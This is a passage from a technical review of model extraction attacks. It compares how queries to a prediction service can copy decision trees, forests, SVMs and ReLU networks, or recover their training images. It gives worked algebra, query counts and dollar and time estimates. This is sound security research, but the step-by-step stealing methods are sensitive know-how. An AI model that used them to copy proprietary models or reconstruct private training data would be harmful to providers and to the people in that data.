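Sander and colleagues attribute the failure on CT Slices to the number of queries, which pushed the attack past the one-hour limit. The bound given earlier partly supports this explanation. At the same search precision and feature range, the bound is about 13 times as high for CT Slices as for Appliances, because l² · d is about 7.95 million (235² × 144) for the CT Slices tree and about 624,000 (158² × 25) for the Appliances tree.

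This is an upper bound, and the attack on Appliances needed far fewer queries than its own bound. If the actual number of queries grew in proportion to the bound, the attack on CT Slices would take about 360,000. At the half-second response time that Tramèr and colleagues measured on BigML, it would run continuously for around 50 hours. That is slow and easy for a provider to notice, but an attacker with a few days could do it.

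Size may not be the whole explanation. The IRS tree from 2016 had 318 leaves and 31 features, so its l² · d is about 3.1 million if all features are treated as numeric. That is 40% of the value for CT Slices, yet the original attack took less than six minutes of computing time on the largest tree in that study. The feature ranges or the way the code handles many features could also have contributed.

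The reported 145 queries are only one more than the number of features, so the best run probably sent one starting input, changed each feature once, found no split and stopped. In that case, the score of 0.03 is for a copy that had learned no splits, and the later, finer runs that might have succeeded ran out of time. One failure under a one-hour limit is weak evidence for Sander and colleagues' conclusion that extracting larger regression trees currently requires a side channel, meaning information that leaks from the hardware.

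### What the scores can and cannot compare

Exact matching is a poor score for most regression models, as in the earlier example of a copy that was always 0.05 too high. It suits trees better because a path-finding copy stores the numbers that the target returned, so it matches the target's output exactly whenever it places an input in the right leaf.

The score still penalizes regression trees more than classification trees. A copy that puts an input in the wrong leaf of a regression tree almost always returns the wrong number, even if the two leaves differ by only a few dollars. In a two-class tree, the wrong leaf often has the right label anyway. Always answering with the more common label would match at least half of the inputs, so the Diabetes copy's 0.54 is at most 0.04 better than a constant answer. For a regression tree, a constant answer matches only the inputs in a single leaf.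 The gap between 0.54 and 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the attack learned much more about the Diabetes tree than about the CT Slices tree.

R² would penalize near misses less, but the CT Slices result would probably still be poor. If the copy did return the same number for every input, its R² would be zero at best.

Across the two studies, path-finding fully recovered three of four regression trees. It recovered two of six classification trees from labels with confidence values, and none of eight from labels alone. The higher success rate on regression trees agrees with the theory, but four regression trees are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds, and the trees also differ in size, depth and number of features. The 2026 test had only two regression trees, so a different time limit could have moved the success rate from 50% to 100%. Neither study attacked the same tree both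 with its numeric output visible and with only a thresholded label.

### Forests and boosted trees

Many services combine several trees. A random forest trains many trees on varied samples of the data and returns their average or majority vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. In both cases, the answer doesn't identify a leaf in any one tree. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this would make ensembles harder to copy, but they didn't test it.

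An attacker can also copy a forest without recovering its individual trees, because any forest is equivalent to one large tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that recovers this large tree from a service that explains its labels with counterfactuals. The attacker asks for the counterfactual of the point in the middle of the input space. Each feature that differs between the two reveals a threshold, and the attacker splits the space there. The attacker repeats this within each part and stops splitting a part when the service reports that no input in it has a different label.

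The attack guarantees a copy that gives the same label as the target on every input. On single classification trees, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. On random forests trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, it also matched the target perfectly, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the total size of the forest. Large forests contain much redundancy, so the equivalent single tree can be relatively small.

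In the worst case, the attacker needs far more queries. If a model has n thresholds spread evenly over p features, the number of queries can grow as (n/p)ᵖ. Ten features with five thresholds each would give almost 10 million. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), this line of work judges an attack by comparing the number of queries it makes with the fewest that someone who already knew the model would need. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other attack that repeatedly divides the input space in this way can do better than theirs by that measure.

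The attack also needs the service to return the true nearest counterfactual, as the attacks on linear classifiers do, and to search only within a region the attacker specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer this. Less exact attacks require less of the service. Oksuz and colleagues list one by Kuppa and Le-Khac on gradient-boosted trees and neural networks for security tasks, in which ordinary counterfactuals produced better copies than predictions alone.

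These experiments on ensembles all used classifiers, so they don't show whether a regression forest would be easier to copy. In principle, path-finding could work on one, because each combination of leaves, one from every tree, covers its own region of the input space and usually has its own average, which can serve as the identifier.

The difficulty is the number of regions. A forest usually has far more than two trees, but even two trees with 100 leaves each can overlap in up to 10,000 regions, which raises the l² in the bound 10,000-fold over a single tree. The identifiers would also no longer be reliably unique. If 10,000 averages were scattered at random over a million possible values, about 50 pairs would coincide.

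## Support vector machines and support vector regression

Unlike a tree, a support vector machine (SVM) computes a score that changes smoothly with the input, so for some of these models the attacker can go back to solving equations. An SVM is a classifier that returns "yes" when the score is positive and "no" otherwise. Support vector regression (SVR) returns the score itself. Both use the formula

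f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x) + b.

Here x₁ to xₙ are records from the training data, and the weights α₁ to αₙ and the offset b come from training. The kernel K measures how similar the new input is to each record. Records with a weight of zero drop out of the formula, and the rest are the support vectors.

The two methods differ in how they set the weights. SVM training finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. SVR training, which Smola and Schölkopf describe in *A tutorial on support vector regression* (accepted in 2003), ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance for house prices is $5,000, houses whose predicted prices are off by less than that get a weight of zero.

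An SVM doesn't compute class probabilities, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked SVMs using only their labels. In practice, then, an attacker gets a number from support vector regression but only a label from an SVM classifier. The kernel also matters, because it determines whether an attacker has a practical way to copy the model exactly.

### Kernels that reduce to equations

The linear kernel is xᵢ·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. With this kernel, the formula reduces to one weight per input plus an offset. The SVR is therefore a linear regression, and an attacker can recover it with d + 1 queries.

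The quadratic kernel is (xᵢ·x + 1)². Suppose an SVR with two inputs has the support vectors (1, 1) and (0, 2), with weights 1 and −1, and an offset of 3. Multiplying out the squares gives

f(x) = x₁² − 3x₂² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 3.

The attacker knows that the function has this form but not its six coefficients, so six queries are enough:

- (0, 0) returns 3, which is the constant.
- (1, 0) and (−1, 0) return 6 and 2. Half their difference is 2, the coefficient of x₁. Their average minus the constant is 1, the coefficient of x₁².
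- (0, 1) and (0, −1) return −2 and 2, which in the same way give −2 for x₂ and −3 for x₂².
- (1, 1) returns 3. The five known terms add up to 1 there, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 2.

With ten inputs there are 66 coefficients: one constant, ten for the inputs, ten for their squares and 45 for the products of pairs. An attacker therefore needs real-valued answers at 66 inputs that give independent equations. The number of support vectors does not matter, because even 2,000 of them would combine into the same 66 coefficients.

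The attacker gets an exact copy without learning the support vectors. In the two-input example, the points (0.625, 1.375) and (0.375, 1.625) with weights 4 and −4 produce the same function.

### The same kernels with labels only

When a quadratic SVM returns only labels, the attacker must first find points on its boundary. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the Lowd–Meek attack still works in principle. The boundary is curved in the original inputs but flat when the attacker treats x₁², x₁x₂ and the other terms as separate inputs.

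Each boundary point gives one equation. For ten inputs, 65 well-chosen points determine the 66 coefficients up to their overall scale. If each point takes 14 steps of binary search, as in the linear example, the attack needs about 910 labels, compared with 66 numeric outputs for the SVR.

The number of coefficients grows quickly for higher powers. A cubic kernel on 100 inputs has 176,851. Ali, Rushdi and Ho (2014), in *Deconstructing Kernel Machines*, found a way around this for SVMs with fewer support vectors than inputs. Their attack sees only labels and works in four steps:

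1. It uses binary search to find a point on the boundary, then about 2d more points close by.
2. It fits a flat surface to these points and takes the direction perpendicular to it. For a polynomial kernel, this direction is always a weighted sum of the support vectors.
3. It repeats this at other places on the boundary until the directions span the same space as the support vectors.
4. It works out the boundary inside that smaller space.

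With m support vectors, the number of queries grows in proportion to d × m for the first three steps and m³ for the last. These steps recover the exact boundary, but again not the original support vectors.

An attacker who sees the score can use the same shortcut with far fewer queries. With 100 input features, estimating one direction from labels takes about 200 boundary points at their settings, and finding those points takes over 2,000 labels. With scores, the attacker can estimate a direction in 101 queries, one at a starting point and one after a small change to each feature.

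Ali and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a model has fewer support vectors than input features. The assumption is plausible for images, which have thousands of pixels, but a model with ten input features can easily have hundreds of support vectors.

### Why the RBF kernel is harder

The radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel is

K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²),

where ‖xᵢ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Each support vector adds a bump to the function, centred on itself.

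A single bump is easy to recover. Suppose a model with one input computes 5·exp(−(x − 2)²), and the attacker knows that γ is 1 and b is 0. The queries x = 0 and x = 1 return 0.0916 and 1.839. The logarithm of the second output divided by the first is 3. For a bump centred on c, this logarithm equals 2c − 1, so c is 2, and either output then gives the height of 5. This method fails with two bumps, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into one part for each bump.

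Multiplying out the RBF kernel doesn't help either, because it produces infinitely many terms, unlike the quadratic kernel. Ali and colleagues could identify the RBF kernel from labels and find the space its support vectors span, but they had no method for recovering the exact boundary.

The model still has a finite number of unknowns. With ten inputs and 200 support vectors, there are 2,000 coordinates, 200 weights and one offset. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit et al., 2025) proves that real-valued answers can determine all the unknowns in models without an offset. For a kernel as smooth as the RBF, more than n(d + 1) random queries are enough, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of support vectors or an overestimate of it. If the example model had no offset, just over 2,200 queries would be enough to leave only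 one function of this form that fits all the answers.

The proof doesn't provide a reliable way to find that function. The RBF kernel makes the equations non-linear, so the attacker can't use the easy method and has to start with a guess and improve it step by step. This search can get stuck on a poor solution, even though the answers contain the information needed to find the function.

Attackers usually train a new model instead, fitting an SVR to the target's numerical predictions or an SVM to its labels. The copy's support vectors come from the attacker's own queries, so the copy can be accurate without containing any of the target's support vectors. If the attacker doesn't know γ, they can train copies with several values and keep the one that best predicts answers held back for testing.

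Tramèr and colleagues also tried extraction on RBF SVMs that returned only labels. Adaptive retraining again worked best. At the largest query budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, the copies matched their targets on over 99% of inputs. Linear classifiers had passed 99% with 827 queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later combined adaptive retraining with a query-selection rule from active learning. None of these experiments included an SVR.

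### Copying an encrypted service

In *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019) attacked both SVMs and SVRs, including models that run under encryption. Their main target was a published design for an indoor-localisation service, which estimates a phone's position from the strength of nearby Wi-Fi signals. Position is a real-valued output, and the service mainly used SVRs with an RBF kernel, according to the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, *Silently Learning your Support Vector Machines Models* (Reith, 2018).

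The thesis divides its attacks the same way as the algebra above. It extracts SVRs with linear and quadratic kernels exactly, and falls back on retraining, including an adaptive version, for other kernels. For SVMs, it builds on the Lowd–Meek attack and retraining.

Copying the localisation model took 854 queries. Reith and colleagues estimated that these would cost $0.09 on Amazon's platform and take seven minutes over the internet, or about half a second each.

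The service used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. This is one way to achieve secure multi-party computation, where the user and the provider compute an answer together without revealing their inputs to each other. Here, the inputs are the user's signal readings and the provider's model.

Encryption doesn't prevent extraction because the user still has to receive the answer. Even if a perfectly trustworthy intermediary replaced the encryption, the attacker would still collect pairs of inputs and outputs, as from an ordinary API. The intermediary would take the readings from the user and the model from the provider, and return only the predicted position. Reith makes this point about any ideal protocol of this kind, however strong its cryptography.

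Encryption can even make an attack harder to notice, because the provider can count the queries and charge for them but can't inspect the inputs for suspicious patterns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack neural networks in the same setting in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

Copying an RBF regression service took 854 queries, while copying label-only RBF SVMs took 2,050. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that regression is easier to copy, because the models had different inputs and training data and the copies were measured differently. Reith and colleagues describe their copy as highly accurate, which for a localisation model means that it predicts positions close to those the original predicts. The 99% for the SVMs is the share of labels that match the original's.

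### Getting the training data back

Copying a kernel model can also expose training records, because the model's formula contains them. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 on kernel logistic regression, a classifier that puts the same kind of formula through a softmax to return probabilities. Their target was an RBF model built on 20 images of handwritten digits. The attacker made 5,000 queries, each of which gave ten equations, for a total of 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. Solving them approximately produced recognisable versions of the original images.

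Barzilai and colleagues extended this to SVMs and to kernel ridge regression, which uses the same formula without the offset and minimises the squared error. They trained each model on 500 images. The attacker knew the kernel and, for both types of model, saw a real-valued score for each class or attribute instead of a label.

The attack starts with random images and random weights. It calculates the output that a model built from them would give for each query, compares it with the target's output, and adjusts the images and weights to reduce the difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, the attack used 500,000 queries and ran for about 11 hours on one graphics processor. The queries would cost $50 at Amazon's old price of $0.0001 each.

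Barzilai and colleagues counted a training image as reconstructed if it and one of the attack's images were each other's closest match. The closest match can still be a poor likeness, so they also reported how many of these pairs passed a threshold for visual similarity.

| Images | Kernel | Model | Reconstructed | Reconstructed with high similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | Ridge regression | 81.2% | 77% |
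| CIFAR-10 | RBF | Ridge regression | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cubic | Ridge regression | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural tangent | Ridge regression | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| CelebA | Laplace | Ridge regression | 81.2% | 57% |
| CelebA | RBF | Ridge regression | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| CelebA | Laplace | SVM | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| CelebA | RBF | SVM | 50.8% | 3.4% |

The Laplace kernel resembles the RBF but uses the distance instead of its square. The neural tangent kernel behaves like a very wide neural network. On CIFAR-10, changing the kernel alone raised the reconstruction rate from 23% to 81%.

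Barzilai and colleagues compared ridge regression and SVMs using the Laplace and RBF kernels, and found no clear difference on CIFAR-10. On CelebA with the Laplace kernel, the attack reconstructed 81.2% of the images from the regression model and 25.0% from the SVM. The gap in the share reconstructed was much smaller with the RBF kernel, but few of the SVM reconstructions were good likenesses with either kernel.

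Both models returned numbers, and both were trained to classify images, with ridge regression treating the class labels as numbers to predict. They differed only in how training set the weights, so this result isn't evidence that numbers leak more than labels. A plausible explanation is that ridge regression training pushes the model to match every image's label exactly, while SVM training stops adjusting for an image once it is safely on the correct side of the boundary. Such an image may end up with little weight, so the SVM's answers may reveal little about it.

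That doesn't explain why the gap was missing on CIFAR-10, but the number of queries might. Barzilai and colleagues suggest that about n(d + C)/C queries should be enough in practice for a model with C outputs, or roughly 154,000 for both data sets. They used more than three times as many on CIFAR-10 but only 162,770 on CelebA, so the CelebA attack had few extra queries if some images were harder to recover.

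### Whether the kernel or the output matters more

The table applies the earlier calculations to a model with ten inputs. The label counts are based on 14 steps of binary search per boundary point and exclude the few queries needed to start each search.

| Kernel | Unknowns | Queries if the service returns the score | Queries if it returns only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 11 | about 140 |
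| Quadratic | 66 | 66 | about 910 |
| RBF, 200 support vectors | about 2,200 | just over 2,200 in theory, with no reliable way to solve the equations | no known exact method |

For the linear and quadratic kernels, hiding the score means an exact copy takes about 13 or 14 times as many queries. Switching from a linear to a quadratic kernel multiplies the number of queries by six with ten input features. With 100 features, the switch raises the number from 101 to 5,151, a factor of 51, for a service that returns its score. Using an RBF kernel has a larger effect than either change because it leaves no practical exact attack, whether or not the service returns its score.

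The kernel therefore matters more for exact recovery than whether the model returns labels or numbers. A quadratic SVM that returns only labels is easier to copy exactly than an RBF regression that returns numeric predictions, even though each label contains far less information than a numeric prediction.

For approximate copies, it is less certain whether the kernel or the output type matters more. With labels only, reaching 99% agreement took about 2.5 times as many queries for RBF models as for linear ones. If returning the score reduces the number of queries for an RBF model by a larger factor, the output type matters more. Attacking the same RBF model once with labels only and once with scores would settle the question.

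## Exact recovery of neural networks from real values and from labels

Attackers have recovered many neural networks almost exactly, even though a network can have far more unknowns than an RBF model and its equations are also non-linear. This is possible because the most common kind of network computes a function made of flat pieces, and attackers can use real-valued answers to find where the pieces meet. They can also find the pieces from labels, but less directly and with more work.

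### Why training a copy falls short

Besides their Fashion-MNIST experiment, Jagielski and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that training can produce an exact copy. Ordinary training adjusts a model using averages over many examples. For deep networks with random weights, methods that use only averages need exponentially more examples as depth increases. Trained networks don't have random weights, so this doesn't prove that training must fail on them. An attack that calculates the weights directly avoids this limit because it compares individual answers.

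Direct attacks also have a worst case, since Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that return zero on almost every input. If each input feature takes one of 256 values, as a pixel does, a network with layers of 30 units can be non-zero on as few as one in 256¹⁰ inputs, or about one in 10²⁴. No attack can reliably find that region with a realistic number of queries, even if the service returns every logit. Exact recovery therefore depends on the target being an ordinary network, not one built to conceal part of its behavior.

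### Flat pieces and bends

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, like a linear model, and then applies an activation function. The most common one is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Consider a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units and a single numeric output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) + 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 10) + 1.

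This is a regression model. As long as neither unit switches between zero and positive, the output is an ordinary linear function. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly. With x₂ fixed at 0, the network has three straight pieces:

- x₁ below 2: 31 − 6x₁
- x₁ between 2 and 5: 27 − 4x₁
- x₁ above 5: 2x₁ − 3

The first unit causes the bend at 2, and the second causes the bend at 5. When both inputs vary, each unit bends the function along a straight line. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.

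### Recovering the network from its numbers

Suppose the attacker knows that the target has two ReLU units but knows none of the weights. The attacker first looks for a bend. Querying x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.01 returns 31 and 30.94, so the slope there is −6. Querying 3 and 3.01 returns 15 and 14.96, a slope of −4. The two lines would meet at x₁ = 2, with a value of 19. A fifth query at that point returns 19, which indicates that the range contains exactly one bend.

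If the attacker had compared x₁ = 0 with x₁ = 8, the two lines would have met at 4.25, with a predicted value of 5.5. The service returns 10 there, so the range must contain more than one bend, and the attacker splits the range. This check comes from Jagielski and colleagues. Binary search needs another query for each extra bit of precision, while this method locates a bend to more than 20 bits with a few queries.

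Next, the attacker measures the slope in each direction on both sides of the bend. At (1.9, 0) the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are −6 and 3, and at (2.1, 0) they are −4 and 9. The second unit contributes the same amount on both sides, so subtracting the slopes removes its contribution. The differences, 2 and 6, come from the first unit alone, so its weight on x₂ must be three times its weight on x₁. Since its sum is zero at (2, 0), the unit computes x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 or a multiple of it. The same procedure at the other bend gives differences of 6 and −3, so the second unit computes a multiple of 2x₁ − x₂ − 10.

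The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the network unchanged. But the attacker needs the sign, which determines the side of the bend where the unit is active. To find it, the attacker moves both ways from (2, 0) along a line that leaves the second unit's sum unchanged. The network returns 20.4 at (2.1, 0.2), but at (1.9, −0.2) it returns 19, the same value as at the bend, so the first unit is active on the side of (2.1, 0.2).

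After finding the second unit's sign in the same way, the attacker can calculate both hidden values for any input. Only the two output weights and the constant are still unknown, and the attacker can find them by linear regression. The answers the attacker already has at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), which are 31, 19 and 7, are enough to determine them. The copy then matches the target everywhere, including its scale.

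The same attack works against a classifier that returns its logits, or probabilities that the attacker can convert into differences between logits. Ten logits help the attacker only a little more than one number would, because every logit depends on the same hidden units and changes slope at the same inputs.

### What the early attacks achieved

Jagielski and colleagues ran this attack on networks with one hidden layer that returned logits. They needed about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 parameters trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The copy predicted the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. Copying a network with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, and the copy predicted a different label from the original on two images.

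The attack had trouble with larger networks because about one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight gives its unit a wrong offset, which affects the unit's output on every input. To fix this, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights and trained the remaining parameters on the target's answers. For one network with 128 hidden units, this raised label agreement from 80% to 99.75%.

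*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attacks to deeper networks. It treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher and borrowed methods from code-breaking. All the target networks returned one number, so these are attacks on regression models in form, although some of the networks were trained on digits. The table lists the number of inputs, the units in each hidden layer and the single output. The last column gives an upper bound on the difference between the copy and the target over the whole input region tested.

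| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Carlini and colleagues also list results for the earlier attack on the first two architectures. It used at most half as many queries, but the bounds on its largest error were about 23 and 34. Jagielski and colleagues had reported near-perfect label agreement for networks of similar size. An extracted model can therefore match almost all of a classifier's labels even when its numerical outputs would be too inaccurate for a useful copy of a regression model.

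Extra layers increased the number of queries needed to recover each parameter. The 784-128-1 network took about 30 queries per parameter, and the much smaller 80-40-20-1 network took 92. A linear regression with 784 inputs takes one query per parameter, or 785 in total.

### Adding layers

In a deeper network, an attacker who finds a bend doesn't know which layer caused it. Carlini and colleagues collect many bends and treat each one as if it came from the first layer. They can then pick out the real first-layer bends, because those from the same unit give the same weights, while bends from deeper layers give results that don't match. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and repeat the process on the second layer, using that output as its input.

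However, the attacker can't freely set the inputs to a deeper layer. At any point, about half of the units feeding that layer output zero, and a weight on a zero input has no measurable effect. The attacker therefore has to combine partial results from several bends of the same unit.

Finding the signs was harder. If a network's hidden layers are wider than its input, the attacker often can't change one unit without changing the others, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer. A layer with 20 units has about a million combinations, but one with 256 units has about 10⁷⁷. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this search by making small changes to the input and measuring how much the output changed. They demonstrated the attack on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. It still required real-valued answers.

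### Corners in the decision boundary

Both groups behind the early attacks considered returning only labels a defence. To see why, suppose the example service returns only whether f(x) is above 40. Along the line x₂ = 0, the label changes at x₁ = −1.5 and x₁ = 21.5. The bends at x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 5 both lie where the answer is "no", so the label doesn't change there and the attacker can miss them.

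The bends do affect the shape of the decision boundary. From (−1.5, 0) to (−1, 1), the boundary is a straight line with slope 2. At (−1, 1), the slope drops to 4/9. This corner lies on the first unit's line, x₁ + 3x₂ = 2. An attacker can find the corner from labels alone by using binary search to locate points on the boundary and following the boundary until its direction changes.

A corner like this is a dual point, a point on both the decision boundary and some unit's bend. One corner doesn't determine the direction of the unit's line, and in this small example the boundary crosses the line only once. In a larger network, the boundary can cross the same unit's surface in many places, so the attacker groups the dual points that belong to the same unit and fits a hyperplane through them.

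*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first exact attack on ReLU networks from labels. The attack worked only on two-class networks with very few units. It also required a looser definition of an exact copy, allowing f̂(x) = c·f(x) for some unknown positive c, because labels don't reveal the scale of f, just as they don't reveal the scale of a linear classifier.

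In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used dual points to attack a much larger network, which had four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters and sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. To find a unit's sign, their method starts at a dual point and follows the decision boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer bends it again. The next bend tends to come sooner on the side where the unit is active, because values in later layers tend to change faster there.

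Any one comparison can be wrong, so the attack takes a majority vote over many dual points. If 55% of the comparisons give the correct sign, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence. The attack found the correct sign for all 832 hidden units, although 13 needed a second round of voting.

An attacker who sees only labels can detect only the units that affect the decision boundary. Missing the other units may do no harm if the attacker wants to reproduce only the labels, but a copy meant to reproduce the real-valued outputs would be wrong wherever those units affect them.

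### Query counts side by side

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between real-valued and label-only answers. They attacked LeNet-5, a small image network, using only labels, and quoted the result of an earlier attack on the same architecture that used logits. Both attacks recovered the two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The other rows show their attack on a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units, where they recovered the weights but not the signs.

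| Target | Part recovered | Answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | logits | 164 million |
| LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | label | 2.1 billion |
| 64-unit network | first hidden layer | label | 21 million |
| 64-unit network | second hidden layer | label | 1.8 billion |
| 64-unit network | 26 of 64 units in the third hidden layer | label | 4.9 billion |

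On LeNet-5, the label-only attack took about 13 times as many queries as the attack using real values. That is close to the factor for linear and quadratic kernels, but this may be a coincidence because the two LeNet-5 results come from different papers and methods. Despite needing more queries, the label-only attack was faster, taking 13 hours rather than 42, and recovered the weights more precisely.

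A rougher comparison gives a larger gap. Recovering the first hidden layer of the 64-unit network, which has about 4,100 weights, took 21 million labels. Recovering the whole 80-40-20-1 regression network, including the signs, took 370,000 numeric answers for 4,020 parameters. The first attack used about 56 times as many answers, although the networks differ in depth and width.

In both comparisons, a ReLU network that returns a number is easier to recover exactly than one that returns only a label, and its outputs also reveal the scale. Neither comparison suggests that a regression network is easier to recover than a classifier that returns its logits.

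### Polynomial cost and practical cost

The papers on label-only attacks often describe their cost as polynomial or exponential. Polynomial cost grows as a fixed power of the network's size, while exponential cost multiplies with each added unit. For the 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues, the computing time for n units in k hidden layers grows roughly as

n · 2^(n² + n + k).

For four units in two layers, this is about 17 million. For ten units in two layers, it is about 5 × 10³⁴, which no computer could handle.

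An attack that runs in polynomial time can still be impractical. The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues has to compare dual points in pairs to find those that belong to the same unit. They left the time for this step out of their experiment and expected it to take weeks if done naively. Chen and colleagues later timed a small sample of comparisons on the same architecture. Each took about 2.3 seconds, so the 1.3 billion comparisons needed to group 100,000 dual points for the first layer would take 94 years on their machine. Their own method calculates an approximate weight direction for each dual point and compares those directions instead, which cut the work on the first layer to 6.4 hours.

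Neither experiment attacked this network entirely from the outside. Carlini and colleagues calculated slopes from the target's actual weights instead of estimating them from labels, and assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. Chen and colleagues also used the target's internals to find the dual points, though their attacks on LeNet-5 and the 64-unit network used only labels.

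Researchers also dispute whether the label-only attack always runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), point to units that are active on almost every input. Such a unit acts as part of a linear function and hardly ever produces a bend, so finding a bend can take an enormous number of queries. They propose recovering the missing information from later layers. For the separate problem of recovering signs, *Normal Alignment* (2026) replaces an earlier voting test with one based on the directions of the boundary's flat pieces, and reports recovering every sign exactly in polynomial time. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also addresses sign recovery.

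Even an attack that finishes quickly in a laboratory may be too expensive against a paid service. Suppose a service charges Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query and takes half a second to answer, and the attacker sends queries one at a time. The label-only attack on LeNet-5 would then cost about $209,000 and take 33 years, while the attack using logits would cost about $16,400 and take 2.6 years. Extracting the 784-128-1 regression network would cost about $300 and take 17 days.

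### What the attacker needs

The largest targets in these experiments had around a million parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 52% of test images correctly. Exact recovery hasn't come close to the size of an image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied by training, which had 193 million parameters.

Numerical precision limits how many layers an attack can recover. The early attacks assumed that the service calculates and returns 64-bit numbers. In the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, slope measurements gave first-layer weights with an error of about 10⁻⁶. The error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, enough to prevent recovery of the third. They solved this by using the approximate weights to predict where each unit should bend, finding the true bends nearby and recalculating the weights. A service that rounds its answers coarsely would hide the small differences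 the attack relies on. A label-only attack doesn't measure differences between outputs, but it still has to locate the decision boundary very precisely.

The method also depends on the activation function. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no sharp bends to find, and Carlini and colleagues called the ReLU their only fundamental assumption. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have since published attacks on networks with other activations. Most attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units. Two papers from September 2026 address unknown architectures: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*.

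Finally, the attacker must be able to send any input they like. The CIFAR-10 network was designed for pixel values between 0 and 1, but Carlini and colleagues started their sign recovery from random points with values between −5 and 5. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would reject such inputs. It would also limit pixel changes to steps of 1/255, which are far too coarse for measuring slopes or tracing a boundary. A regression service that accepts decimal measurements, such as floor area or distance, may give the attacker much finer control.

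## Image classifiers copied from full probabilities and from top labels

An attacker can train a copy on the target's outputs for ordinary image files, without the fine control over inputs that exact recovery requires. The copy can have a different architecture from the target. Most published attacks use this method. Many of them target classifiers for the same task, CIFAR-10, so they give the best evidence on how much a provider gains by hiding its probabilities.

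### Training on the target's answers

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker collects images without labels. They may show the same kinds of object that the target classifies, show something unrelated, or come from an image generator.
2. The attacker sends each image to the target and records the answer.
3. The attacker trains a network on these pairs, often starting from one that has already learned from a public collection of photographs. This head start is called pre-training.
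4. In some attacks, the partly trained copy then helps to choose or create the next images, and the attacker returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Training adjusts the copy to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the target's. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* uses the standard loss for classifiers, the cross-entropy. If the target returns probabilities q₁ to q_K for an image and the copy returns p₁ to p_K, the loss is

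−(q₁ ln p₁ + … + q_K ln p_K).

When the service returns only a label, the attacker sets q to 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The loss is then just −ln p for the labelled class. (Copies of regression models use a different loss, such as the squared error.)

Suppose the target gives an image probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for truck. Copy A returns the same probabilities, while copy B returns 0.60 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.35 for truck. If the attacker sees only the label "cat", both copies have a loss of 0.51, and the attacker can't tell from this image that B is worse. With the full probabilities, A's loss is 0.82, the lowest possible for this image, and B's is 1.41.

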